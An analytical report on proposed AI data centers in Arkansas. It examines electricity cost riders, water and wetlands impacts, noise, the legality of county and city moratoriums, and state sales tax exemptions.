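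During construction the rider mostly collects carrying costs, so Arkansas Advanced Energy goes too far when it says customers are already paying the full amount for new generation. The group also calls the arrangement double dipping, but Entergy does not gain twice from Google's money if customers receive full credit for it. The regulators question whether that credit is large enough, which is a narrower and more damaging objection.

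### Entergy's savings claims

Entergy has put the benefits to its customers at $1.1 billion for Google's agreement and up to $1.7 billion for the Google and AVAIO projects together, Deltaplex News reported. On its question-and-answer page, Entergy now promises $2.1 billion in "customer savings" from Google alone.

The newest estimate of savings is hard to accept without an explanation. It is nearly identical to Entergy's total for what Google will pay, but those payments save other customers money only to the extent that they exceed the cost of serving Google. Entergy may have revised its estimate, but the $1.1 billion figure has better support because the company says it submitted evidence for that figure to the commission.

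Spread evenly over 735,000 customers and 20 years, $1.1 billion would be about $6 a month per customer. Households would probably get less, since large industrial customers buy much more power. The estimate depends on Google reaching its planned demand and on Entergy building new capacity at the expected cost. AVAIO's share is even less certain because its campus was not under construction in August.

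In a press release on August 27, Entergy (2026) said that money from data centers had begun to lower customers' bills under its "Fair Share Plus" pledge, a promise that data centers will pay more than their own costs. The release was about the whole company, which operates in four states. In Arkansas, Google had not yet started taking service, and the rider had been raising bills since June.

Google's separate $25 million fund will pay for weatherization, energy efficiency and the training of energy workers in Crittenden County, where West Memphis is, and the surrounding area. A household that gets new insulation could save more than the rider costs it. But the fund does not serve most of Entergy's customers, and it does not affect who pays for Cypress.

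### The rate case

Entergy also has a general rate case before the commission. In February it asked to raise the amount it may collect from retail customers from $1.28 billion to $2.00 billion a year, according to the Arkansas Public Service Commission's *Quarterly Report on Status of Utility Rate Applications* (2026). The report estimates the effect on an average residential bill at only $1.16 a month, most likely because most of the increase would move charges customers already pay through riders into the basic rate. In July, Entergy Arkansas (2026) filed separately for an $8.8 million reduction under its formula rate plan, a yearly adjustment.

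The commission scheduled its main hearing for November 4 and 5, after public sessions in places including Batesville and El Dorado, according to Arkansas Advanced Energy's *Arkansas Regulatory Updates*. Those cities are the seats of Independence and Union, two of the counties that paused data centers, so residents there had a chance to speak to the commission, which sets their electricity prices.

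Walmart, a large customer, opposes the increase. It argues that the commission should consider how much riders and similar mechanisms reduce Entergy's risk when setting the profit shareholders may earn, according to Arkansas Advanced Energy's *Rates, Risk and Return*. Investors normally receive a higher return for bearing the risk of a long construction project, but the 2025 act moved part of that risk to customers. The commission's decision would also apply to the plants under construction, because the rider uses the return on equity set in the latest general rate case.

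## Water, wetlands and noise

The owner of a data center can choose a cooling system that uses millions of gallons of water a day or one that uses almost none, so a county or city has more control over water than over electricity prices. Julie Blackwood, the justice of the peace who sponsored Pulaski County's draft rules, said in May that local water supplies were her main worry, according to the Arkansas Advocate's *‘They own it’* (2026). Utility figures suggest that Little Rock has plenty of water for the two projects nearby, but that some rural systems would not have enough for similar ones. Damage to wetlands depends more on where a company builds, and federal law now protects fewer of them.

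### How cooling uses water

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. Evaporative cooling removes the heat in four steps:

1. Water in indoor pipes picks up heat from the computers or the air around them.
2. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a second supply of water, which pumps send to a cooling tower outside.
3. Fans pull air through the tower. Some of the water evaporates and carries heat away, and the rest goes around again.
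4. Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the operator regularly drains some of the water to the sewer and adds fresh water to make up the loss.

A closed-loop system can do without the tower:

1. The operator fills sealed pipes with coolant once and tops them up occasionally.
2. The coolant picks up heat and flows to radiators outside, where fans blow air across it, much as in a car.
3. On days when the outside air is too warm, refrigeration units do the rest of the cooling.

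Evaporative cooling became standard because it works well and saves energy, according to the University of Georgia. Radiators and refrigeration use more electricity, especially on hot afternoons, when air conditioners are also running. A council that rules out evaporative cooling therefore saves water but adds to peak electricity demand. That may be a bad trade where water is plentiful and the utility is already building power plants, as in central Arkansas.

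The Kansas Department of Commerce's *DC Mythbuster* (2026), a guide that favors data centers, estimates that a 100 MW data center uses about 530,000 gallons of water a day with evaporative cooling and none with air cooling.

Tad Bohannon, chief executive of Central Arkansas Water, told the Pulaski quorum court that both companies had promised to recirculate their cooling water, Vrbin reported. That promise leaves unclear how much water they would use, because cooling towers also recirculate water but lose a lot of it to evaporation.

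Serverfarm says a closed-loop system will keep water use low in Clarksville. "Closed-loop" describes the pipes near the computers, and some operators connect those pipes to an evaporative tower outside, which uses water. The claim is believable if Serverfarm uses dry radiators, but the Arkansas Advocate's account gives no water figure. Clarksville could resolve the question by publishing a daily limit in gallons and writing it into the company's water contract.

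### Demand and capacity

| Project | Reported water demand | Cooling | Water utility's spare capacity on its busiest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Port of Little Rock | Possibly 4 million gallons on the hottest days | Not chosen | 31 million gallons |
| AVAIO, near Wrightsville | About 200,000 gallons a day in warm months, almost none in cold ones | Recirculating | The same 31 million gallons |
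| Google, West Memphis | No figure | Air | No figure |
| Serverfarm, Clarksville | No figure | Closed-loop | No figure |
| Unnamed company, Conway | No figure | Not reported | No figure |
| Bentaus, Miller County | No figure | Not reported | No figure |

Bohannon said in May that one of the two Pulaski County centers could use 4 million gallons on the hottest days of the year. The Arkansas Advocate's report doesn't name the center, but it is probably Google's, since AVAIO's project manager gave a much lower figure for AVAIO's. Even if AVAIO's center expanded to 1,000 MW and its water use grew in proportion, it would average about 1.3 million gallons a day in warm months.

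Central Arkansas Water's *Water Production* lists 157 million gallons a day of treatment capacity and a highest daily demand of 126 million. If both data centers had been running on that day, demand would have reached 130.2 million gallons, 26.8 million below capacity. Supply in a drought depends on the utility's two lakes, which can reliably provide 120 million gallons a day. Average demand is 62 million, and a data center using 4 million every day would raise it to 66 million. These figures are at least two years old, but demand would have to have grown a great deal since then for the data centers to push it past either limit.

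Four million gallons a day is still a lot for the single building Google has announced. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so that much water could cool a center of roughly 300 MW, even if a quarter of it were drained off without evaporating. Serverfarm's first building is the same size as Google's and would draw 108 MW.

The wastewater figure fits one building much better. Little Rock's wastewater utility, LRWRA, has committed to treat 300,000 gallons a day from Google, according to its *Data Centers FAQs* (2026). Google's evaporative center in Pryor, Oklahoma, returns about a quarter of its water to the river, according to Investigate Midwest's figures. At that ratio, 300,000 gallons of wastewater would mean an intake of about 1.2 million gallons a day, enough to cool about 100 MW.

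Bohannon's figure may therefore describe a larger campus, or a maximum that Google would rarely reach. Google has told Latitude Media that its agreements elsewhere set the maximum a site could draw in an emergency such as a fire, not its normal use. In Botetourt County, Virginia, officials agreed to supply a Google project with up to 2 million gallons a day, possibly rising to 8 million.

AVAIO's number implies a very different design. If all 200,000 gallons evaporated, they would remove only about a seventh of the heat from a 150 MW center, so air would have to remove the rest. Relying on air is better for the water supply but probably increases electricity demand in summer.

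LRWRA has about 8 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity at its plant near the port. Google paid for the study that found the plant could handle the company's wastewater, but the funding is less of a concern because the margin is wide. Even if Google drew 4 million gallons a day and returned a quarter of it, the wastewater would use only an eighth of the spare capacity. The utility has no plans to supply recycled water for cooling, although recycled water would reduce Google's use of drinking water. It will not treat AVAIO's wastewater because that site is outside its service area.

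Both utilities promise that other customers will not pay to serve the data centers. The wastewater utility's promise is more specific because it commits Google to paying for any studies, improvements or infrastructure its project needs.

Google's *Hello, Little Rock!* says the company would not use groundwater for cooling at the port. Google has not chosen a cooling system, so Little Rock's rules could still affect which one it picks. Under the May draft's bracketed limit of half a liter per kilowatt-hour, a center could use 4 million gallons a day only if it were at least about 1,260 MW. If the city enforces that limit daily, Google will need a system that uses less water. A yearly average would be much easier to meet, because low use in winter could offset heavy use in August. Little Rock's reporting rule would require the center to disclose its water use but not to reduce it.

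For a small water system, a data center's total water use matters more than its efficiency. The Arkansas Department of Health's *Additional Information on Public Water System* lists a capacity of about 6.05 million gallons a day and a peak demand of 5.55 million for the Conway County Regional Water District, which serves none of the announced projects. The remaining half million gallons would be enough for AVAIO's first phase, but a center using 4 million gallons a day would need eight times that amount. In Grant County, south of Little Rock, an official of the Little Creek Water Association said the association might not be able to supply a proposed data center at all, according to *Water needs low for data center but questions remain* (Tate, 2025).

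Independence County's worry about capacity is therefore reasonable for a large evaporative center, though a rule requiring dry cooling would meet most of it.

Blackwood also worried about pollution and cited a Meta data center in Georgia that she said had turned drinking water brown. Construction at the Pulaski County sites is unlikely to discolor the public supply, because the utility's lakes are west of Little Rock and both sites are southeast of it. Households with their own wells near AVAIO's land have more reason for concern. The county could require the company to test nearby wells before and during construction, so the owners would have evidence if their water changed.

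### Wetlands at the port

A company needs a permit from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers before it fills a wetland or stream that the Clean Water Act protects. *Nationwide Permits/Clean Water Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mitchell Williams, describes two kinds. The Corps issues an individual permit after reviewing one project, while a nationwide permit authorizes in advance any work that fits its description. The Corps reissued 56 nationwide permits in January 2026 and addressed data centers in them. The nationwide permits for commercial buildings generally allow no more than half an acre of fill, so a company that wants to fill more usually needs an individual permit.

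To get a wetland permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, a company must avoid wetlands where practicable, limit damage to the rest and compensate for what it destroys. Companies often do this last part by buying credits from a mitigation bank, which restores or protects wetlands elsewhere. The Corps also publishes a notice and takes public comments. According to a summary on JD Supra, the notice for a trail in Pulaski County covered floodplains, endangered species and cultural resources, and the county planned to buy about 92 wetland credits.

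A Corps notice for a data center in the Little Rock area, apparently Google's, lists 16.8 acres of wetlands and more than 6,000 feet of streams to be filled. The wetlands would make up about 4% of the land Google's intermediary bought at the port, which White River Now put at roughly 380 acres. The notice also describes 1.43 million square feet of building, nearly five times what Google has announced. If the notice is for Google's site, the company is seeking permission for a much larger campus than the one publicly discussed, which would also help explain the 4 million gallons.

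In Federal News Network's *Army Corps reviews Google data center proposal, seeks public input* (2026), Jay Townsend of the Corps said the focus was on "helping the applicant get to 'yes'" within the law. An office with that approach is unlikely to refuse a permit outright, though it could still require Google to move a building or buy more credits.

Google's plans for a one-gigawatt data center in Van Buren Township, Michigan, have drawn the same objection. The company would fill 13.55 acres of wetlands in a county that has already lost 90% of its wetlands to development. Environmental advocates ask why Google can't build on old industrial land, Planet Detroit (2026) reported. That question also applies at the port, because a data center does not have to be near water and a company therefore has to explain why no practicable site would do less damage.

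### Wetlands at AVAIO's site

Cline (2026) reported that a shift in wetlands policy had sped up a $6 billion data center project that belongs to AVAIO, not Google. The Mississippi River Basin Ag & Water Desk, a journalism network, published the investigation, *Inside the federal push for a $6 billion data center*, in November 2026.

In *Sackett v. EPA* (2023), the Supreme Court limited Clean Water Act protection to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to a relatively permanent body of water. Before the ruling, the Act could also protect a wetland that significantly affected a river or lake downstream, even without a visible link. In November 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Army Corps of Engineers proposed narrowing the definition of protected waters further.

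A developer can ask the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers to decide which wetlands on a site still qualify for federal protection. The developer can fill any that don't without a federal permit, and so without the public notice, search for alternatives or mitigation credits that a permit can require. The Corps' *Pre-2015 Regulatory Regime Approved Jurisdictional Determination in Light of Sackett v. EPA* applies this process to a 255-acre site southwest of Magnolia, in southern Arkansas, that is unrelated to data centers. The site had about 46 acres of wetlands, and the Corps found that at least one forested wetland of 4.5 acres had no federal protection.

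Willson (2026) reports in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* that dozens of data centers have moved through federal permitting faster because of the ruling. Five are in Indiana, where developers avoided needing federal permits, according to Gerber (2026) in *How 5 Indiana data centers avoided needing federal water permits*.

Fish Creek, on the eastern edge of AVAIO's land, still has federal protection. The status of the streams and wetlands that feed it is uncertain, Cline reported, and the project could affect some of them. Their status determines how much AVAIO can fill without a permit. Filling a small tributary can send mud or faster runoff into a protected creek, even if the new legal limit leaves the tributary itself unprotected.

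### Flooding and the loss of land

Platt reported that some residents fear filling wetlands will increase flooding. The concern is sound in principle, because wetlands hold stormwater and release it slowly, while it runs off roofs and parking lots right away. An extra foot of stormwater across the 16.8 acres in the Corps notice would be about 5.5 million gallons. Mitigation credits don't replace that storage for the neighbors if the restored wetland is miles away.

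A city or county could adopt a rule requiring ponds on the site that hold as much stormwater as the old wetlands did and release it no faster. This would address complaints about flooding better than those about habitat, since a detention pond is a poor substitute for a bottomland forest. To save the forest, the company would have to move the buildings or choose another site. A county could protect wetlands with a setback rule even where federal law no longer applies.

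Residents at the May quorum court meeting also objected to the loss of farmland. Better cooling or drainage wouldn't prevent that, because the campus would still take up 760 acres. AVAIO Digital (2026) has promised to keep natural forest between its buildings and the neighbors, which could hide the buildings, but the land would still change. Cline reported that by November, logging trucks were passing one family's home in southeast Pulaski County early each morning.

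### Noise and generators

None of the six projects has opened, so there are no noise measurements yet. The steady sound would come mostly from cooling fans. A dry cooling system usually needs more fans than an evaporative one, so a rule that saves water can make a site louder. Google promises sound walls, setbacks, quieter equipment and a study of the expected noise at each site.

In open air, the sound from a single machine falls by about six decibels each time the distance doubles, so equipment that measures 70 decibels at 250 feet would measure about 58 at 1,000 feet. If AVAIO's site is close to square, its middle is roughly half a mile from the edge, which gives the company plenty of room to keep noisy equipment away from houses. Serverfarm has much less room at its Clarksville site, which is next to a hospital.

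Noise is the easiest of these objections to address with a rule, because an inspector can check a decibel limit at the property line. A larger campus has more fans but must meet the same limit. Little Rock's draft has such a limit but suspends it when generators run during a power outage. Backup generators also produce exhaust, and a center with several hundred megawatts of computers may need more than a hundred of them. A rule that favors batteries, like Fayetteville's, would reduce both the noise and the exhaust.

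## Whether counties and cities have the legal power to stop a data center

Arkansas counties and cities probably have the power to pause data centers for a short time, though a pause of several years would be harder to defend. Officials in Little Rock and Pulaski County cited a 2023 state law, Act 851, as an obstacle. But that law protects cryptocurrency mines, and the legislature removed most of its limits on local governments in 2024. As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known lawsuit over an Arkansas pause or attorney general's opinion on data center moratoriums. The best guides are the earlier dispute over cryptocurrency mines, an opinion on wind farms, and cases from other states.

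### Where the power comes from

Amendment 55 to the state constitution and the statutes that carry it out let a county's quorum court pass local laws on any subject that the constitution and state law do not expressly put off limits, as long as those laws do not contradict the state's general laws. Ezel's *Can an Arkansas city or county ban cryptocurrency or digital asset mining*, a page from a legal research service, reproduces a 2023 opinion in which Attorney General Tim Griffin cited both rules. Section 14-17-209 of the Arkansas Code also gives counties the power to zone.

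Little Rock cited the planning and zoning statutes beginning at section 14-56-401 and the home rule statute at section 14-43-601 for its August moratorium proposal. It also cited its police powers, a government's general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. A city like Little Rock already issues building, grading and site permits, so it can pause data centers by telling staff to stop approving their permits.

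A city's zoning power ends at the city limits. Until 2025, Arkansas cities could also zone some land just outside, but Act 314 of that year took that authority away. Griffin concluded in May 2026 that counties now have exclusive jurisdiction over unincorporated land, according to the opinion in Ezel's *After Arkansas Act 314 of 2025, can cities still plan and zone*. Russellville therefore can't extend its pause to sites outside the city, and only the county could restrict data centers there.

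Developers could also cite the rule, repeated in Griffin's 2026 opinion, that any substantial doubt about whether a municipal corporation has a power is resolved against it. Griffin included counties in that category. A county would have a good response, because the legislature had expressly repealed the power at issue in that opinion, while a quorum court has by default every local legislative power that no law expressly prohibits.

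### What a county without zoning can enforce

Griffin has described moratoriums as interim zoning measures that halt local approvals. That description fits Russellville better than Independence County, where a company needed no local approval to build. Because the county has no permits to withhold, it presumably has to use its general legislative power to forbid the construction itself. A developer could argue that such a ban amounts to zoning and that the justices skipped the procedures zoning requires.

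Rules about how a data center operates are less open to that objection. Conway's city council passed an ordinance in July 2023 that covers every data center, including cryptocurrency mines, and doesn't depend on a zoning category. The draft in City of Conway's *Special City Council Agenda* (2023) works like this:

1. The developer mails a notice to everyone within half a mile.
2. An independent acoustic engineer measures the existing sound at eight points along the property line.
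3. A design firm draws up a plan to keep the noise below 65 decibels by day and 55 at night at the neighbor's property line.
4. The engineer measures again with the finished center's equipment running at full capacity, and the center can't open until it passes.
5. The operator repeats the study every year.

An operator that keeps breaking the limit faces a fine of $500 a day, or about $182,500 a year, which is trivial for a billion-dollar project. The city's power to keep the center closed until it complies is a much stronger threat.

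The City of Conway's *Minutes of the City Council* (2023) record a 6–0 vote for the ordinance, which the city wrote with help from the Arkansas Municipal League. The director of code enforcement told the council that the city had no equipment to measure the noise. A rural county would probably have to hire someone to measure it.

If Conway has kept the ordinance, it applies to the $1 billion data center now proposed there. A county without zoning could adopt much the same rules, which would change a project but not stop it.

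### The 2023 dispute over cryptocurrency mines

In April 2023 the legislature almost unanimously passed Act 851, the Arkansas Data Centers Act, which barred local governments from singling out cryptocurrency mines for stricter rules. These mines run large numbers of computers to verify transactions and earn digital currency, and the fans that cool the machines can be very loud. Rep. Rick McClure, a Republican who wrote the act, said no one had spoken against it in committee or on the floor.

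Counties noticed the act after it passed. The Association of Arkansas Counties began work on a model noise ordinance in May and sent it out in June, hoping counties would pass ordinances before the act took effect on August 1. Arkansas Online's *Counties race to pass crypto mining limits* reported in July that at least a dozen had done so. In Faulkner County, justices of the peace started from the model but removed its references to cryptocurrency and its provisions on noise studies and permits. Two lawyers for mining companies attended the county's meeting and later warned that an ordinance in conflict with the act would be unenforceable even if passed before August.

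Platt, in *Senator*, reported that a state senator wanted a special session to repeal the act before it took effect.

Harrison's city council passed a moratorium, Ordinance 1515, on May 30, 2023, after Green Digital applied to build a crypto mine with a 10 MW power contract and an estimated investment of $2.5 million. The planning commission rejected the company's development permit the same day, according to New Country 102.9's *City of Harrison acts on crypto mining proposal*. The city then set noise limits of 60 decibels by day and 50 at night, KHOZ's *Harrison passes noise ordinance relating to data centers* reported.

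With those limits in place, City Attorney Nancy Cartwright suggested ending the moratorium because she thought the city might no longer need it and lifting it would help avoid liability. Some council members worried that it was too soon, according to New Country 102.9's *Proposal to drop crypto mining moratorium discussed by Harrison City Council*. The council repealed the moratorium on November 28. *Arkansas Moratoria* attributes the repeal to the city's legal exposure under the state's "right to mine" rules.

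Arkansas County, in the east of the state, had just found out that this exposure was real. In July 2023 it had set noise limits that the mining company Jones Digital was willing to follow, but in October the quorum court passed stricter ones, with a limit of 45 decibels at night. The company would also have had to notify every hunter who used land within ten miles, according to Hall Booth Smith's *Decrypting “Crypto” in Arkansas's Regulatory Landscape*, an article by a lawyer who had represented mining companies.

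Jones Digital sued the county, and U.S. District Judge Lee Rudofsky blocked the October ordinance because it conflicted with Act 851. The county had a chance to present evidence of pollution or harm to people, but Rudofsky found no proof of either, Arkansas Business' *DeWitt Bitcoin Mine Gets Court Victory as Judge Strikes Noise Ordinance* reported. In May 2024 the county agreed to pay the company $90,000, according to Little Rock Public Radio's *Crypto company wins judgment in lawsuit against Arkansas County* (2024).

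The case shows the risk of targeting one company with little evidence, but it is much weaker authority against a 2026 pause because the legislature rewrote the law days after the settlement.

### Whether Act 851 covers AI data centers

The act, the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1799* (2023), defines a "digital asset mining business" but not a "data center", despite its title. The definition covers a group of computers at one site that uses more than 1 MW on average to generate digital assets by securing a blockchain network. A blockchain is the shared record behind a cryptocurrency. An AI data center can use hundreds of megawatts, but it falls outside the definition because it doesn't generate digital assets this way.

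The act mentions data centers mainly as a comparison for mines. It barred local governments from imposing a requirement on a mine that they did not also impose on a data center, but it did not prevent them from setting stricter rules for data centers than for mines. The legislature included a finding that data centers "create jobs, pay taxes, and provide general economic value", but a statement of purpose doesn't restrict counties.

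Acts 173 and 174 of 2024 then removed most of the limits. The table compares the original prohibitions with the current version, Ark. Code § 14-1-605.

| What Act 851 barred local governments from doing | After the 2024 acts |
|---|---|
| Setting special noise limits for mining at home | Removed |
| Imposing requirements on mines that differ from those on data centers | Removed |
| Rezoning a mine's area without following state law and local zoning rules | Kept |
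| Rezoning with the intent or effect of discriminating against a mine | Removed |

The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 174 of the Fiscal Session* (2024) required crypto mines to get a state permit and let local governments regulate them in ways consistent with state and federal law.

Mayor Scott's claim that Act 851 prevents an outright ban therefore looks wrong for AI data centers. The claim may come from Griffin's 2023 opinion, in which he concluded that a city or county could not ban cryptocurrency mines. He relied on a section that lets a mine operate if it follows the applicable rules, and Act 174 did not amend that section. If a county defines "data center" broadly enough to include mines, as Conway did, a miner could still challenge the moratorium.

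The obvious fix is to exempt crypto mines from the moratorium, though residents who remember the noise may dislike that. A six-month pause would also look less like a ban on mining than a five-year one. Griffin did not discuss moratoriums in that opinion. Ezel's *Did the AG opine on what local-government powers remain* explains that he declined to answer six other questions about local power over mines, including whether cities could require buffers around schools, because the Jones Digital case was pending.

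In April 2025 a federal judge complicated the 2024 changes by barring state officials from enforcing any part of Act 174, because its limits on foreign ownership of mines probably conflict with federal law (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, *Notice of Preliminary Injunction Order*, 2025). A federal appeals court heard arguments in a related case in January 2026 (KTLO, *Federal Appeals Court weighs Arkansas laws on foreign land ownership*, 2026).

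A miner might argue that the order revived the 2023 limits. That seems doubtful, because the order binds state officials rather than counties and does not mention Act 173, which amended the same section. Even if the limits returned in full, they would protect mines, not AI data centers.

### The Hill County suit

Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium in June 2026 after a developer, RCM Hill, sued for $100 million. In its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), RCM Hill said that it had spent nearly $1 million over 16 months on plans for a 1,235 MW data center, and that the county judge had confirmed in writing that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permit.

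The commissioners adopted the moratorium on May 12 by a vote of three to two. The county attorney had told them, "I don't believe you have the legal authority to enact" one. According to the complaint, the county judge called the moratorium illegal at the hearing and then voted for it.

RCM Hill's claim that the Texas county had exceeded its powers would be much weaker in Arkansas, where counties have both general legislative authority and a zoning statute. Texas counties typically lack the zoning authority that cities there have, Goldenstein reported in The Texas Tribune. RCM Hill also brought claims under the U.S. Constitution, which a developer could bring against an Arkansas county too.

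The complaint also shows how a short pause can set a project back. RCM Hill had to attest by July 10 that it had every local approval it needed, or lose its place in a study by the Texas grid operator. It expected losing its place to delay the project by a year or more. A six-month pause like Russellville's could do similar harm to a company whose deadline fell within it, though no such company has come forward there.

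Hill County's pause had some benefits. The county judge told Goldenstein that some of the less desirable projects left during the pause and that officials learned of other projects they hadn't known about.

*Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (Arauz Peña, 2026) reports that developers' legal challenges are making it hard for other Texas counties to regulate data centers. Developers elsewhere have also sued, claiming that moratoriums expressly target them and violate their right to due process, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*.

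A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's lawsuit over a data center moratorium, partly because the developer was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it had, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The developer can file again.

A company tied to the developer Trent Overhue failed to get an injunction against the moratorium in Greene County, Missouri (Drew, 2026, *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case*). That leaves the moratorium in force for now but doesn't settle whether it is legal. Drew (2026) reported in *Contentions over data center development prompt suits across the Ozarks* that Overhue and his companies are involved in four suits in four counties. The story's tags include Benton County, which is probably the one in Missouri rather than Arkansas, since the other three counties are in Missouri.

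To get a federal court in Arkansas to block a moratorium before trial, a developer would have to show likely irreparable harm and a strong enough case. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Arkansas, normally requires more than a "fair chance" of winning when someone challenges a democratically enacted law. If judges apply that standard to a quorum court's ordinance, a county with a reasonable record of its reasons should have a good chance of keeping its moratorium in place during the case.

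### Vested rights

A developer has a vested right when it has gone so far under the existing rules that a government can no longer apply new ones to its project. Under the test in Little Rock's August proposal, the developer must have a final city permit or approval and must have spent heavily in reliance on it. The proposal describes this test as Arkansas common law, which is law that comes from court decisions.

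The proposal lists what city officials would weigh:

- how much the company has spent on construction at the site, compared with the project's total cost
- whether it has signed utility, environmental or service contracts it can't cancel
- how much it has physically built

AVAIO's power contract could count under that list if the company can't cancel it, but the contract would not replace the missing permit. The proposal would not have covered AVAIO's site anyway, because the site is outside the city.

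The permit requirement is hard to apply in a county that issues no permits for data centers. A company there could have lawfully bought land and started work without asking anyone, as RCM Hill was entitled to do before the pause. A court would find it hard to hold the lack of a permit against the company and would more likely look at how much it had built or spent before the ordinance. The lack of rules that worried Independence County's justices could therefore help a developer who started work before August 2026.

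A company that buys land after a moratorium takes effect has a much weaker claim than one that started earlier, whether the pause lasts six months or five years. The length matters more if a developer turns out to have started before the moratorium. A six-month pause might only delay construction, but a five-year pause could end the project and would give the developer far more reason to sue.

### Taking of property

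The Fifth Amendment requires a government to pay for private property it takes. An owner can claim that a regulation restricts property so severely that it amounts to a taking. If the regulation leaves the land with some value, courts generally weigh the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the regulation.

RCM Hill claimed that the pause threatened to destroy all of its site's economic value. That claim is weak because the company measured its loss against the price it had agreed to pay, about $100,000 an acre. The county appraised most of the land at $7,100 an acre, and at that value the 800 acres would still be worth about $5.7 million as farmland. RCM Hill also had contracts to buy the land but did not yet own it, so it could have faced the same problem over its property interest as the Tennessee developer.

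A longer moratorium causes a larger loss. If a developer discounts future income at 8% a year, a six-month delay reduces the value of the right to build by about 4%, and a five-year delay reduces it by about 32%. The landowner can still farm or sell the land in the meantime, so neither loss proves a taking, but an owner could make a serious argument that the larger one is a taking.

The leading federal case, *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), gives some support to long pauses. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The majority added that halts of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. Russellville's pause is well inside that range. Independence County's is almost twice as long as Lake Tahoe's.

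A developer would probably also cite Arkansas's Private Property Protection Act of 2015, which concerns compensation for government actions that reduce the value of land. The act's definition of a taking and its exemptions would determine whether a temporary halt qualifies. A county attorney should resolve that question before relying on federal cases alone.

Little Rock's proposal tried to deal with takings claims inside city government by letting owners petition the planning commission, and then the Board of Directors, for relief. To win on takings grounds, an owner had to show that the pause removed all economically viable use of the land and also served no legitimate public purpose. Few owners would have won, because a city can nearly always name a public purpose. RCM Hill's lawyers cited *Knick v. Township of Scott*, a 2019 Supreme Court decision that lets owners take such claims directly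 to federal court, and a Little Rock owner could have tried to do the same.

### When a pause is too long to be temporary

Griffin's most useful opinion for counties is about wind turbines. In September 2025 he concluded that local governments may pause turbine construction, according to the text in Ezel's *Can an Arkansas city or county temporarily pause wind turbine construction*. He gave no maximum length. He wrote that the validity of a particular moratorium depends on whether:

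- its length is reasonable
- the government acted in good faith and responded promptly to the issue that made the pause necessary
- it serves a legitimate public purpose
- it complies with other laws, including zoning procedures

Attorney General Tim Griffin's opinion doesn't bind a court. He also relied on Act 945 of 2025, which expressly lets local governments pass wind rules stricter than the state's, and he cited no similar law for data centers. Still, his test draws on general zoning law, so a judge could easily apply it to data centers.

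Russellville's six-month moratorium would probably survive a court challenge, because the council set up a committee to recommend rules and the committee was meeting within about a month. Repeated extensions would be riskier, since a judge could consider their combined length and ask why the rules were still unfinished.

Independence County's moratorium would be harder to defend. The county acted promptly, before any project arrived, and protecting water and power supplies is a legitimate purpose. But it would have to explain why it needed until August 2031, and it has no known committee or timetable. A developer who sued in 2029 could ask what the justices had learned in three years. Saying that they were still watching other counties would be a poor answer unless someone had kept a record of what they saw.

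## What the state should do: tax exemptions, a statewide pause or local choice

When Arkansas legislators convene on January 11, 2027, they could settle much of the legal uncertainty about local pauses by expressly allowing or forbidding them. So far they have done neither for AI data centers. They have made the state more attractive to data center companies with a sales tax exemption in 2023, a broader one in 2025 and a law that helps utilities finance new power plants. That leaves counties and cities to decide whether to turn a project away.

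### What the sales tax exemption covers

Act 819 of 2023 created the tax exemption for data centers. The version of the statute on CounselStack covers equipment, "eligible data center costs," services used to build or run the center, and electricity. To qualify, a company had to get a positive cost-benefit analysis from the Arkansas Economic Development Commission, the state's business recruitment agency. It also had to meet minimums for investment and pay, according to Sales Tax Institute's *Arkansas Enacts Exemption for Qualifying Data Centers*.

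Act 548 of 2025 relaxed those terms starting October 1, 2025, according to the law firm Wright Lindsey Jennings (2025). Sen. Jonathan Dismang and Rep. Aaron Pilkington, the Republican who represents Clarksville, sponsored the act. It passed the Senate 24–4 and the House 76–9, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Another law firm, Kutak Rock, gives the fullest explanation of the act in *Expansion of the Sales and Use Tax Data Center Exemption* (2025).

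| | 2023 rules | 2025 rules, single site | 2025 rules, "large" center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum investment | $500 million | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Time allowed | Five years from the occupancy certificate | Five years from the start of construction | Five years or ten (summaries of the act differ) |
| Minimum pay in Arkansas | $1 million a year | $1 million a year for two years | $3 million a year for two years |

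The word "large" is misleading because in the act it means a center with two or more separate locations joined by fiber. A campus on one site, such as AVAIO's $6 billion first phase, presumably has to meet only the $1 million requirement, however much it costs. The category is useful to a company that wants to add a smaller site that would not qualify by itself.

About 17 people earning $60,000 each would meet the $1 million requirement, and they don't have to work for the data center company. Act 548 counts what contractors pay people for services in the state, which could include guards, cleaners and electricians. The two years begin in the calendar year after the center opens. A company still building later phases then may also be able to count construction wages, and so meet the requirement with very few permanent employees.

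The company must certify its payroll each year, and the state revokes its exemption certificate if payroll falls below the required minimum, according to Kutak Rock. But the minimum is so low that a working data center is unlikely to miss it.

### A worked example

The state sales tax rate is 6.5%. The table applies it to two hypothetical companies that buy only equipment and pay the minimum wages.

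| | Single site | "Large" center |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt equipment | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| State sales tax the company avoids | $65 million | $130 million |
| Pay required over two years | $2 million | $6 million |

Most of the required pay goes to workers rather than the state. If Arkansas collected 4% of that pay in income tax, the state would get $80,000 from the single-site company's payroll over the two years.

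The $65 million is for one round of purchases. Replacement computers would presumably also be exempt, long after the payroll test has ended. The electricity exemption applies every year. Google's data center in West Memphis could use about 4.2 million megawatt-hours a year at full demand. At an assumed price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost $252 million a year, and the state tax on it would be about $16 million.

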